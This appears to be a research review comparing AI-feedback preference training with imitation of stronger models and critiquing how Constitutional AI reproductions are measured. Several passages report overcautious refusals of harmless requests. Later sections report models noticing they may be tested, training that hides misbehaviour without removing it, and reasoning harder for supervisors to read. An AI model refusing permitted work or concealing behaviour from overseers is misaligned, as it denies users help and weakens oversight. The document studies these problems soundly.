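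For those questions, the remaining option is to check the judge's labels against people's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats a model's label as a proxy for the probability that a person would prefer an answer, and examines how much of the model's bias carries over into the trained assistant. It describes recent work that combines many cheap model labels with a few careful human ones and proves conditions under which the result recovers human preferences. A university group could afford this method because only the small set needs human labellers.

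## Testing whether AI feedback adds more than copying a stronger model

A model that can judge answers can usually write them too, so a group that pays GPT-4 to compare answers could instead pay it to answer the prompts, then train its own model to imitate the results. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), from Stanford University and Toyota Research Institute, compared the two options in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They suspected that much of the success of the open recipes of 2023 came from a change of model, not from preference training.

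### Two changes at once

In those recipes, the student usually began by imitating GPT-3.5, which had written most of the answers in the popular training sets. GPT-4 then judged pairs of answers, and the student trained on those judgments. Zephyr, for example, learned from UltraChat conversations before it learned from UltraFeedback ratings. Scores rose after the second stage, but the rise could have come from replacing imitation with comparisons or from replacing GPT-3.5 with a much stronger model.

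To separate the effect of AI feedback from that of imitation, Sharma and colleagues used the same prompts for every method, taken from about 46,000 single-turn conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared ChatGPT conversations. They trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. In the imitation runs, the student learned from a teacher's answers to all the prompts. In the feedback runs, it imitated the teacher on 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on a judge's comparisons of two answers to each of the other 90%. Limiting imitation to 10% sacrificed little performance, since Llama 7B had improved only slightly when they raised the share to 100%.

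The design favoured feedback in two ways. Each pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the student, because this worked better than two answers from the student. The judge also graded the finished models, using the same prompt to compare their answers with text-davinci-003's on the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, so feedback trained the student on the preferences that the test measured. The tuning favoured imitation, because the researchers tried three learning rates for it and only one for DPO.

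For models first trained to imitate GPT-3.5, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude could raise the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. The only exception was Llama 7B with GPT-4 feedback, which gained much less. But every base model did as well or better when it was trained to imitate answers from the model that had given the feedback, without any feedback. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. When Claude supplied both, Llama 7B ended up worse than after imitation alone.

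Imitation may also use less computation, because writing one answer can take less than reading a prompt and two answers to compare them. People find judging easier than writing, and may not put much effort into writing thousands of good answers, so Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback. They conclude only that replacing people with a model in a procedure designed for people may be a poor use of the model, not that AI feedback is useless.

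### Why imitation might win

Llama 7B's small gain had two possible explanations. Its answers might have been too poor to learn from, or the model itself might have been bad at learning from preferences. The researchers tested this by swapping the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, both of which had first imitated GPT-3.5. The win rates were:

| Student | Trained on Llama 7B's pairs | Trained on Mistral 7B's pairs |
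|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the student made a difference of 23.5 points, compared with 2.6 for changing the data, which is not much more than the standard error of about 1.7 on each figure. Preference training evidently depends heavily on the base model. However, the swap may understate the importance of the answers, because if these pairs were like those in the main experiments, half of the answers in both datasets came from GPT-3.5.

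Sharma and colleagues use a toy model to explain the advantage of imitation. It is a bandit problem, a simple choice among actions with different rewards, and its 100 actions stand for possible answers. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. One copy of the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's choices. Another learns from 500,000 pairs of the student's own choices, with the better one always labelled correctly. This second copy's new probabilities follow the formula behind DPO, which multiplies each old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the learned score and $\beta$ is 0.1.

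Suppose the student gives a mediocre answer 10% of the time and an excellent one once in ten million, and the excellent one scores 0.4 higher. Training multiplies the excellent answer's relative probability by $e^{4}$, or about 55, but it remains some 18,000 times less likely than the mediocre one. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.02 would raise the multiplier to about 485 million, enough to make the excellent answer more likely than the mediocre one. But the excellent answer would probably not have appeared in the 500,000 pairs, so its score would be a guess, and training with such a low $\beta$ would strongly favor any answers whose guessed scores were too high.

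In the toy model, the imitator's choices vary more but have a higher average reward. The student that learned from comparisons improves but still falls well short, because the judge can only pick from the answers that were sampled.

This explains why training on GPT-4's verdicts about answers from GPT-3.5 and a weak student couldn't match training on GPT-4's own answers. It doesn't explain why feedback added so little when GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, since every pair then included a GPT-4 answer. A likelier reason is that the student had access to GPT-4's answers to all the prompts with either method. The judge probably preferred those answers to the student's nearly every time, so its verdicts added little new information.

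The evidence is also limited to one instruction-following benchmark, with no test of harmlessness, and to 2023 models trained on stored answers. Grader bias towards familiar text may have raised the scores of models trained to imitate a stronger one, since *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judge models, found that most judges favoured answers from their own model family.

### When the judge is not stronger

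The finding doesn't count against Anthropic's 2022 paper, because its pipeline had no stronger model to copy. Imitating the pipeline's judge wouldn't have been much use either. The judge was a base model, which can recognise a less harmful answer when given a choice but isn't an assistant and writes poor answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review, repeats the finding in its account of the method that Anthropic introduced, where a reader could easily take it as a criticism of the 2022 paper.

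Crowdworkers rather than the judge evaluated the models, and they found the final assistant much less harmful than the first-stage model. This is good evidence that the second stage helped, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI feedback, because the second stage also added human comparisons on helpfulness and about 965,000 prompts. Bai and colleagues did not report results for a model that put the same effort into more revisions and imitation.

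Sharma and colleagues' criticism applies better to some later reproductions, such as Zhang's, which used GPT-4o to judge Llama 3-8B. Without a run that trained Llama 3-8B to imitate GPT-4o's answers to the same harmful questions, we can't tell whether the judging helped more than imitation would have.

Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* found in two experiments, both rated by people, that the judge doesn't have to be stronger than the student. In the summarisation experiment, raters preferred the model trained on such a judge's feedback to the supervised model it started from 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the judge was much larger. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on a stronger model. However, the supervised model had learned from weak examples, which were summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts. Raters preferred the main feedback-trained model's output to those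 summaries 79% of the time, so imitating summaries by the judge might have helped just as much as its feedback.

The helpful-dialogue experiment is more convincing. Raters preferred the trained model 66% of the time, and copying the judge could hardly have produced this gain, because the student started out as the same model as the judge. So training on a model's judgments can add something beyond what copying its ordinary answers would.

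In the same paper, raters considered 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% before either. The judge was much larger than the model being trained, and the comparison was with the ordinary supervised model, so Sharma and colleagues' question of whether AI feedback adds more than copying a stronger model remains open for harmlessness.

### Preference training without a judge

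By 2025, researchers could separate the judge's verdicts from the rest of preference training. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington, Ai2 and Carnegie Mellon University started from the supervised 8-billion-parameter version of Ai2's Tülu 3. Ai2's own recipe for the next stage collects answers from many models, some with over 70 billion parameters, and has GPT-4o score them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced all of this with answers from two small Qwen 2.5 models and always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred.

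| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Ai2's original data, scored by GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| 3-billion-parameter model preferred to 1.5-billion one | 63.4 |
| The same small-model answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |

The student gained about as much when no model stronger than itself was used. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and its labels made little difference to the student's average score. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for over a third of the gain in the third row, but the student's score on the MATH competition problems also rose, from 31.2 to 42.6.

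Sharma and colleagues found that preference training added little after a model had imitated a strong teacher. But preference training added about six points to Tülu 3's supervised version, which had already learned from GPT-4o and human answers. Training the same model to imitate a 72-billion-parameter Qwen helped less than training it to prefer the 3-billion-parameter model's answers to worse ones. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the student's earlier training may explain this.

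A smaller experiment shows why the bandit is a poor guide here. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. After imitating answers with three sections, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three sections to two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. With the preference reversed, it wrote 1.1. Training in the bandit only reweights separate actions, whereas a language model can learn a direction, such as "more headings", and follow it far beyond the data, which can lead it to surpass its teachers or produce absurd answers.

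Geng and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simple classifier. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between a classifier and the correct one, so that a higher $\alpha$ means higher accuracy. A student with $\alpha_0$ learns to prefer the labels of a teacher with $\alpha_c$ to those of a worse teacher with $\alpha_r$. In a model with enough dimensions, suitably short training is very likely to help if

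$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, n > 0$$

where $n$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points towards the student's existing errors. Take a student with $\alpha_0 = 0.6$, which is right about 70% of the time, and teachers with 0.3 and 0.1, which are right about 60% and 53% of the time. The first term is 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128, so training helps as long as $n$ is below about 0.21. With many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles and $n$ is usually close to zero. Two teachers that are both worse than the student can therefore improve it.

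A quality gap between the two answers doesn't always improve the student. Training it to prefer answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made it worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are much better than the student's own, DPO teaches it to avoid good behaviour.

Ai2 then used the idea in a full-scale model, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). The team started with a supervised 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that scored 70.3 on average. Training it further to imitate answers from Qwen3-32B lowered the score to 64.5. Using DPO instead to train it to prefer those same answers over a tiny Qwen3 model's answers raised the score to 72.9. Qwen3-32B itself scored 83.2, so imitating a model can stop helping even when that model is much stronger.

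### One model as both teacher and judge

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) comes closer to repeating the 2024 test. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was either teacher or judge on the same user prompts. As a judge, it compared pairs of the student's own answers. One version scored the answers on general quality, and another scored them against a checklist written for each prompt, with short programs checking items such as word counts.

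| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Imitating the larger model | 69.8 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Feedback on general quality | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Feedback with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three benchmarks test whether answers meet explicit requirements, and the other two test general chat. On AlpacaEval, the benchmark that Sharma and colleagues used, imitation again did as well as the best feedback. On the other four, imitation made the student worse, while checklist feedback improved it. Checklist feedback also beats imitation on AlpacaEval, by 37.1 to 33.3, when scores are adjusted for answer length. The 2024 conclusion may therefore depend partly on the use of a single benchmark.

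The starting model matters too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already trained as an assistant, while Sharma and colleagues started from base models. When the checklist team started from the Qwen base model, supervised training on the existing answers in the prompt collection did better than checklist feedback on FollowBench (55.8 against 51.7), though slightly worse on IFEval and InFoBench. So imitation seems hard to beat for turning a base model into an assistant, and feedback seems more useful after that.

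Feedback on general quality lowered all five scores, so the checklists were essential. Each checklist resembles a small constitution for its prompt, which is encouraging for CAI. But the team did not test CAI itself, and its checklist scores picked the safer answer much less often than specialised preference models did (71.4% against 90.5% and 93.0%).

### New answers during training

Sharma and colleagues collected all their preference pairs before starting DPO. In online training, the student keeps writing new answers for the judge to compare, so good answers that were initially rare can become common enough to reinforce. Online training might therefore overcome the limit in the bandit example, and it is closer to the 2022 method.

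*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that models trained on stored pairs were better at telling good answers from bad but wrote worse answers than models trained online. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason, proving that a learner restricted to answers from its starting model can need exponentially more answers than one that keeps sampling new ones as it trains. It also warns that repeated training on one AI judge can make a model degenerate.

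The judge must be able to assess the student's new answers, though. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained a weak judge on human comparisons, then used it to label pairs of answers for a stronger student, Qwen2.5-3B. Stored pairs worked better than online ones, because the student's new answers differed from those the judge was trained on. A general-purpose judge may adapt more easily. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports that online DPO could improve a 7-billion-parameter model for images and text with a judge of the same size, although a 34-billion-parameter judge helped more consistently.

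These papers compare kinds of feedback, so they don't show whether any of them beats imitation. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does include a form of imitation, in which the student writes an answer and learns to match a 27-billion-parameter teacher's probabilities for each word. Online reinforcement learning scored higher than this imitation on text, image and video tasks for both student sizes.

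Later work mostly narrows the 2024 finding. Imitating the judge is still the baseline to beat when the student starts as a base model or has learned from a weak teacher. But when the student has already learned from good answers, preference training can improve it in ways that further imitation does not, sometimes without a judge.

### Control runs for a new study

A group that wants to show that its constitution and judge improved a model needs to rule out simpler explanations. The following runs would do most of that:

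| Run | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Imitate the original teacher on all the prompts | Whether more of the same imitation would have been enough |
| Imitate the judge's answers, written with the constitution in its prompt | Whether the verdicts add anything to copying the judge |
| Imitate the judge, then train on its feedback | Whether feedback still helps once the weak teacher is gone |
| Imitate only the preferred answers | Whether the contrast with rejected answers matters |
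| Label the same pairs at random, or by which model wrote each answer | Whether the judge's verdicts matter |
| Have the judge label the same pairs without the constitution | Whether the principles matter |
| Use the starting model as the judge | Whether the judge has to be stronger |
| Have the same judge compare new answers during training | Whether the stored answers were holding the student back |

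In the second run, the judge's prompt has to include the constitution. Otherwise the student learns the judge's usual standards, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the values. If the budget is small, this run and the one that removes the constitution should come first, since they test the two claims that CAI papers make most often.

Everything else should stay the same. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of how to choose pairs for online DPO, is a good example. It keeps the prompts, starting model and training budget fixed, and uses one model to label pairs and another to evaluate the results. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* adds a check that takes little extra work. It keeps the finished answers and rescores them with other judges. All eight judges ranked its three main methods in the same order.

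A negative result needs checking as well. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses only some of its parameters for each word. Training it with DPO on Olmo 3's preference pairs initially lowered its accuracy below that of the supervised version, but DPO improved its answers after the developers turned off a mechanism that spreads work evenly across its parts. A comparison should therefore give each method the same amount of tuning and run each with several random seeds.

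A university could do all of this. Sharma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on A100 processors in about an hour per pass through their full set of training examples, and they have released their code and data.

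## Measuring whether a reproduction worked

Control runs can show which part of the training changed a score, but they don't show whether the score measures the right thing. In 2022 Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose between answers and told them to prefer a reasoned answer to an evasive one. Most academic reproductions instead count harmful answers, usually with a language model as the judge. A model that flatly refuses every harmful request would get a perfect score on the academic test, but on Anthropic's it would lose to an equally harmless model that gave its reasons.

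### What the crowdworkers judged

Bai and colleagues based their Elo scores on 10,274 choices about helpfulness and 8,135 about harmlessness, or about 860 and 680 comparisons for the average model version. In the standard Elo formula, the probability that people choose model A over model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_A - E_B)/400}}$$

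The difference between two models' Elo scores determines how often one is expected to beat the other. A 200-point lead, for example, corresponds to a 76% win rate. Adding 500 points to every model's score would leave these rates unchanged, so a university group can't compare its own Elo scores with Anthropic's. It would have to include Anthropic's models in the same test, and Anthropic never released them.

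The instruction about evasiveness was new. In earlier tests, Anthropic had asked workers only for the more harmless reply. It also hired the workers through a different company this time, so the instruction was not the only change.

The new instruction greatly affected the results for the older type of assistant, which Anthropic had trained on human labels for harm. Its harmlessness Elo fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. Bai and colleagues also used a model to predict, on a scale from 0 to 4, how successful a red-teamer had been at getting harmful content. By this measure, the same assistant became steadily less harmful during training, based on 256 answers to each of 64 held-out prompts. The judgment of whether training had improved the assistant therefore depended on whether evasiveness counted against it.

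Bai and colleagues describe the CAI assistant as "virtually never evasive", but they support this with sample answers rather than a measured rate. They also give only examples of harshness and stock reassurances, the signs of over-training, neither of which would raise a count of harmful answers. When asked whether white people were superior to other races, one model rejected the idea, then assured the user that they were valued exactly as they were.

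### A flat refusal gets full marks

The usual academic measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. This rate doesn't reflect whether a model explains its refusals. A program that always prints "I can't help with that" would score 0%, the best possible result. A model that explains its objections to 95 out of 100 harmful requests and gives harmful answers to the other five would score 5% and rank below the program.

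Zhang printed an example from the Llama 3-8B experiment that shows how this preference can also enter the training data. A user asks which bank robbers were the most effective at getting away with it. The first answer begins "I'm sorry, but I'm not able to provide any information" and claims that the question would take an immense amount of research. The second notes that bank robbery is a serious crime and that the success of some robbers is no reason to celebrate them. When asked to compare the answers for toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias and choose the less harmful one, the judge, GPT-4o, chose the first.

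That choice is defensible under the principle, which doesn't mention evasiveness or honesty. But DPO then trains the model towards refusing, with a bad excuse, a question you could answer from any history book. Anthropic's crowdworkers would probably have picked the other answer, although it doesn't name any robbers either. We can't tell from one example how often this happened. Zhang didn't test for needless refusals, so we don't know how much of the fall in attack success came with more answers like this one.

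Chacón Menke and Tan kept closer to the original aim by asking for refusals with reasons. Only R1-Llama wrote these consistently, but the main measure, the rate of harmful answers, doesn't distinguish them from refusals without reasons. A better measure would sort the answers into four categories: harmful, refused without a reason, refused with a reason, and answered safely. Researchers could apply it to answers they have already collected.

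A group should grade refusals by the constitution it used, because not every constitution calls for refusals that give reasons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, said that refusals should typically be one sentence and never preachy. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models from six developers against this and other rules. Anthropic's Claude models did poorly on the refusal rule because many of their refusals were long and sounded judgmental, while GPT-4.1 did well.

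### Harmless requests that look harmful

Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench consist of harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process. Minder and colleagues used both alongside their attacks. They compared their small models with SafeLM, an outside model whose developers had filtered and rewritten its training data for safety. SafeLM had a lower attack success rate but refused 33.2% of the harmless requests, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for their own models. It also did worst on their test of whether a model follows the constitution. When they gave SafeLM's base model their own assistant training, needless refusals fell to 17.3% and more attacks succeeded, so SafeLM's resistance to attacks had evidently come partly from a general tendency to refuse.

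The SAMI experiments may show the same problem. When asked how to pick a lock, the base model gave instructions. After training, it said that picking locks was illegal in most jurisdictions and recommended a locksmith. Fränken and colleagues present this as an example of successful training, but it would be a poor answer for a hobbyist or someone locked out of their own shed.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare between papers, because they depend on the number of attempts. Minder and colleagues count most attacks as successful if any of five sampled answers is harmful. A model that gives a harmful answer 10% of the time would then score about 41%.

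### Judges with preferences of their own

If the judge that labelled the training pairs also grades the finished model, its scores may simply reflect its own preferences. Sharma and colleagues' tests carry the same risk. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that a panel of models from different families outperforms any single judge. Rescoring the stored answers is an inexpensive way to use such a panel.

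Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, scored models' compliance using judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. One model's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the judge. Only two models, whose scores were 0.02 apart, swapped places in the ranking. The main judge, a Claude model, did not noticeably favour other Claude models. It is therefore safer to claim that a CAI model beats its baseline than that it complies 80% of the time, unless the gap between the model and its baseline is very small.

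Researchers can also check the judge against human ratings. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 rate answers from 1 to 5 on each principle, then asked 50 people to do the same. The judge agreed with people on whether an answer violated a principle 89% of the time for one constitution and 81% for another, compared with 85% and 80% agreement among people. This is reassuring for that judge and those principles, but another group would have to repeat the check for its own judge and principles.

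Many judges also prefer longer answers. Fränken and colleagues corrected for this in their dialogue experiment by splitting the trained model's answers into those longer than the base model's and the rest. They calculated a win rate for each group and averaged the two. Suppose a model writes longer answers to 200 of 250 prompts and wins 70% of those comparisons, but only 40% of the other 50. Its raw win rate is 64% and its corrected win rate is 55%.

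In this example, the correction gives the 50 shorter answers as much weight as the 200 longer ones, even though the shorter answers' win rate has a standard error of about seven points. It also treats an answer that is one word longer the same as one that is three times as long. Fränken and colleagues didn't use it for summaries, where the principles themselves included brevity.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

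Multiple-choice tests avoid some of these problems because they need no judge, but a model that picks the right option may still write a bad answer. Chacón Menke and Tan tested four models whose refusals had been removed. R1-Llama scored lowest on multiple-choice questions about ethics (67.7%) and about illegal activities, yet it was one of the two models that removed the most harm from their own answers. Qwen2.5 scored 77.4% on the ethics questions, but its critiques often missed harm.

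Minder and colleagues used multiple choice because their small models often hedged or refused when writing freely about dilemmas. The researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave to each option. This gives a usable score for a weak model, but it measures which option the model leans towards, not what it would tell a user. After further training on chemistry texts, the models could no longer answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to start the answer for them.

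### Whether the model follows its constitution

None of these tests shows whether a model follows the particular principles it was trained on. Kyrychenko and colleagues' C3AI checked this by comparing answers before and after training, one principle at a time. Several projects have since developed more thorough tests.

Ahmed and colleagues, from Stanford and Virginia Tech, wrote 2,360 prompts, 20 for each statement in three sets of rules, and tested 16 models on them. At a minimum, they expected a company's model to follow the company's rules when that same model was the judge. Anthropic's model did so 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The researchers chose prompts that had drawn a range of good and bad answers from GPT-4.1, so these figures don't measure how often the models follow the rules in ordinary use. This may also have put GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage. The rules used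 for Google came from Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, so a low score for Gemini doesn't show that Google failed to train it on Google's current rules.

Their judges could also be too literal. Under one OpenAI rule, the assistant should help prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, even though this could save a life. A low score can therefore be a sign of a badly written rule. *Improving Labeling Consistency* looks for such problems by running several judges on the same conversations and tracing their disagreements to unclear passages in the constitution.

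Rhodes and Singer, who work at the company Confidential Core AI, tested each rule with four prompts: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking it. They combined the verdicts into a compliance score,

$$\text{CAS} = 1 - \frac{w_1 v_1 + \dots + w_n v_n}{w_1 + \dots + w_n}$$

in which $v_1$ is the average verdict for the first rule, $v_2$ for the second, and so on. Compliance counts as 0, a marginal answer as 0.5 and a violation as 1. The weight $w$ is 5 for rules worded as requirements and 1.5 for recommendations. Suppose a model breaks a requirement on one prompt in four and a recommendation on all four. Its score is 1 − (5 × 0.25 + 1.5 × 1)/6.5, or about 0.58.

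The formula leaves out prompts that the model declines to engage with. If this model had declined the one prompt on which it broke the requirement, its score would have risen to 0.77. Rhodes and Singer checked for this effect by counting every declined prompt as a violation, which lowered the scores of three main models on the Model Spec by only 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Leaving out declined prompts could raise the score of a CAI model trained mainly to refuse by much more.

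GPT-4o violated OpenAI's strictest rules on 58 of 160 prompts, while Claude Haiku violated Anthropic's strictest rules on none of 88 and Claude Sonnet on three of 87. However, the GPT-4o version was 16 months older than OpenAI's rules. On a matched set of prompts, the newer GPT-5.5 broke 31.7% of the strict rules at least once, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o.

Anthropic's document was also easier to follow. Three models from other companies, Google and Meta, scored 8 to 12 points higher on it than on OpenAI's. After Rhodes and Singer subtracted this difference, no model had a clear advantage on its own company's rules. A high score therefore doesn't show that training on a constitution worked. To show that, researchers have to give the same test to the model before that training, and preferably also to a model trained on a different constitution.

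The researchers also left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content. Their scores therefore provide little evidence about the kind of harm CAI was designed to prevent, and measuring adherence can't replace measuring attack success.

Bell and colleagues, mostly at Duke University, made the effect of a constitution easier to see by choosing principles that models don't normally follow. One is to include a historical parallel from a non-Western context. Without the constitution in its prompt, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 1.68 out of 5. After supervised fine-tuning on 1,664 of its own revised answers, it averaged 4.60. General good behaviour could hardly explain that change. But the researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model sometimes named principles without really following them, which could fool a judge.

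They also counted violations, because rare failures may barely change an average. In one experiment, adding critique and revision to a prompt that already contained the constitution raised the average only from 4.55 to 4.65 but reduced the share of violations from 7.7% to 3.5%.

Minder and colleagues tested where in training a model had learned a principle. They filtered the assistant training data to remove every example that cited a particular article, then checked whether the model still cited it. Models trained on comments about the constitution from the start of pretraining cited it at 21% of the usual rate, while ordinary models never did. This is good evidence that something carried over from pretraining, although a model can cite an article without obeying it.

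Anthropic now measures adherence as well. *Constitutional Adherence*, an outside summary of its method, describes a model that tests adherence to 40 areas of Claude's constitution. It creates situations where the constitution calls for different behavior than a generally well-behaved model would show, and each conversation gets a score from −3 to +3. A university group could copy this design with a much shorter constitution.

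The test situations should differ from the training data. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to a test reduced bad behaviour on that test but not in separate audits. Such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. Newer models may also recognise a test. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model followed the constitution better than the previous Sonnet did, but also mentioned much more often that it might be being tested. "Wet blanket" answers, which are discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, had also become slightly more common. They resemble the harshness that Bai and colleagues noticed in 2022.

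### A set of measurements

For a claimed reproduction of CAI, the following measurements would cover most of these problems:

| Measurement | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Attack success on new requests, with a stated number of attempts | Whether the model gives harmful answers less often |
| Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful | Whether it became safer by refusing more of everything |
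| Share of refusals that give a sound reason | Whether it avoids the evasiveness that Anthropic wanted to remove |
| Quality of ordinary conversations over several turns | How much helpfulness the training cost |
| Frequency of stock phrases, scolding and repeated endings | Whether it was over-trained or has collapsed |
| The same answers scored by judges from other families, with length taken into account | Whether the gain depends on one judge's tastes |
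| Violations of each principle in written answers, before and after training | Whether it follows the constitution more closely than it did |
| The same test on a model trained with a different constitution | Whether the content of the principles made the difference |
| Choices by people who have Anthropic's instruction on evasiveness | Whether the result holds on the closest available match to the 2022 test |

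Only the last row needs human judges, and a small study could detect a large improvement. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, so a CAI model that won 60% of them would be clearly ahead of its baseline.

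## How academic aims came to differ from the original ones

Few academic groups shared Anthropic's 2022 aims, and comparing a model with Anthropic's 2022 result makes most sense for those that did. Bai and colleagues wanted to scale supervision, end evasive answers, make a model's principles transparent and change its behaviour faster. They set out to "reduce human input to an extreme" as an experiment to see whether that could work at all, but their longer-term goal was to make human supervision as effective as possible.

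### What became of the four aims

Of the original aims, reducing the need for human labels persisted the most. Bai and colleagues had mentioned efficiency only as one advantage of scaling supervision, but it soon became an aim in itself. Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm to make experiments cheaper, and Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback because open projects lacked preference data. In 2026, Bell and colleagues still object to methods that need "difficult-to-obtain human annotation data". Their own method, Reflect, also serves the 2022 aim of speed. It needs no training, so a developer who edits the principles sees the effect in the next answer.

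In 2022, transparency meant a readable list of goals, a judge that reasons in writing and an assistant that explains its refusals. Much of the academic work on transparency since then has been about what preference data rewards, and less about the rules a developer writes down. Anthropic produced labels from principles, whereas Findeis and colleagues' Inverse Constitutional AI starts with the labels and looks for the principles behind them. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) complain that with current methods it is often "hard to know what behavior is being rewarded". They say this is also true of written principles, because even detailed ones leave the judge a lot of freedom in weighing one against another.

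Few academic groups measured evasiveness, but some of the original concern with it returned in work on models' character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) asked several versions of Llama 3.1 8B where to buy steroids. The original model replied, "I can't help with that." A version trained to be casual said that steroids are serious and recommended talking to a health professional first, which is close to what Bai and colleagues wanted from a refusal. A poetic version talked about rivers carving stone, which showed more personality than the original refusal but gave no more explanation.

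Academic researchers mostly dropped the aim of supervising models more capable than their supervisors. In the best-known open recipes, GPT-4 judged answers to train models far weaker than itself. Exceptions included SALMON, in which a model judged its own answers, and Tao and Li's experiments with a tiny judge. But Bell, Gaebler, Maiya and their colleagues don't list this kind of supervision among their aims.

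### Loss or sensible adaptation

If AI systems do work that people can't check, people will need to know whether one model can reliably supervise another that is at least as capable. Having GPT-4 judge a 7-billion-parameter student doesn't answer that question, because the judge is more capable than the student. Researchers could have studied it without a frontier model by having a 1-billion-parameter model judge an 8-billion-parameter student, on tasks where people can still check the results. The omission is easy to miss because the name "RLAIF" can make good results with a strong judge look like evidence that AI supervision scales.

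The question has also become more urgent. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This leaves a human or AI supervisor less to read.

Even the 2022 experiments didn't test supervision beyond human ability, since crowdworkers could still tell which answers were harmful. Such supervision is hard to study because researchers need an independent way to know when the supervisor is wrong. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, contrast "hard-to-supervise" problems like this one with failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and jailbreaks. With such benchmarks, a small group can finish a study of jailbreaks and know whether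 its method worked.

Anthropic had better models for studying supervision than universities did, and it kept working on that question. Its *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which Claude looked for ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones. Universities meanwhile took up questions that a company is less credible in judging, such as who should write the principles.

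The case for adaptation seems stronger for 2023, when open models were poor judges and open projects badly needed data, than it does today. Gaebler and colleagues had models of 12 to 20 billion parameters judge their own answers, so a university could now afford to pair a weak judge with a stronger student and see where the supervision fails.

### Applying the principles while answering

Reflect runs a form of critique and revision each time a user asks something, without changing the model's parameters. The model first answers with the whole constitution in its prompt, then rates its answer from 1 to 5 on every principle. If any rating is below 3, the model writes a critique covering the low-scoring principles and revises the answer. Otherwise, the user gets the first answer.

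In Bell and colleagues' example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect their family. The model explains the legal options but gives itself a 2 for considering different cultural perspectives. In its critique, it notes that some communities see gun ownership as part of their identity while others prioritize restrictions. It then adds a short paragraph about this in its revision.

The researchers tested three models on 500 single questions and 500 longer conversations, with a separate constitution for each. GPT-4.1 then rated the answers. The table gives the share of its ratings that counted as violations, first with the constitution in the prompt and then with Reflect added:

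| Model | Single questions, 12 principles | Conversations, 10 principles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7% → 3.5% | 10.4% → 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% → 13.3% | 16.9% → 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% → 2.9% | 13.8% → 7.7% |

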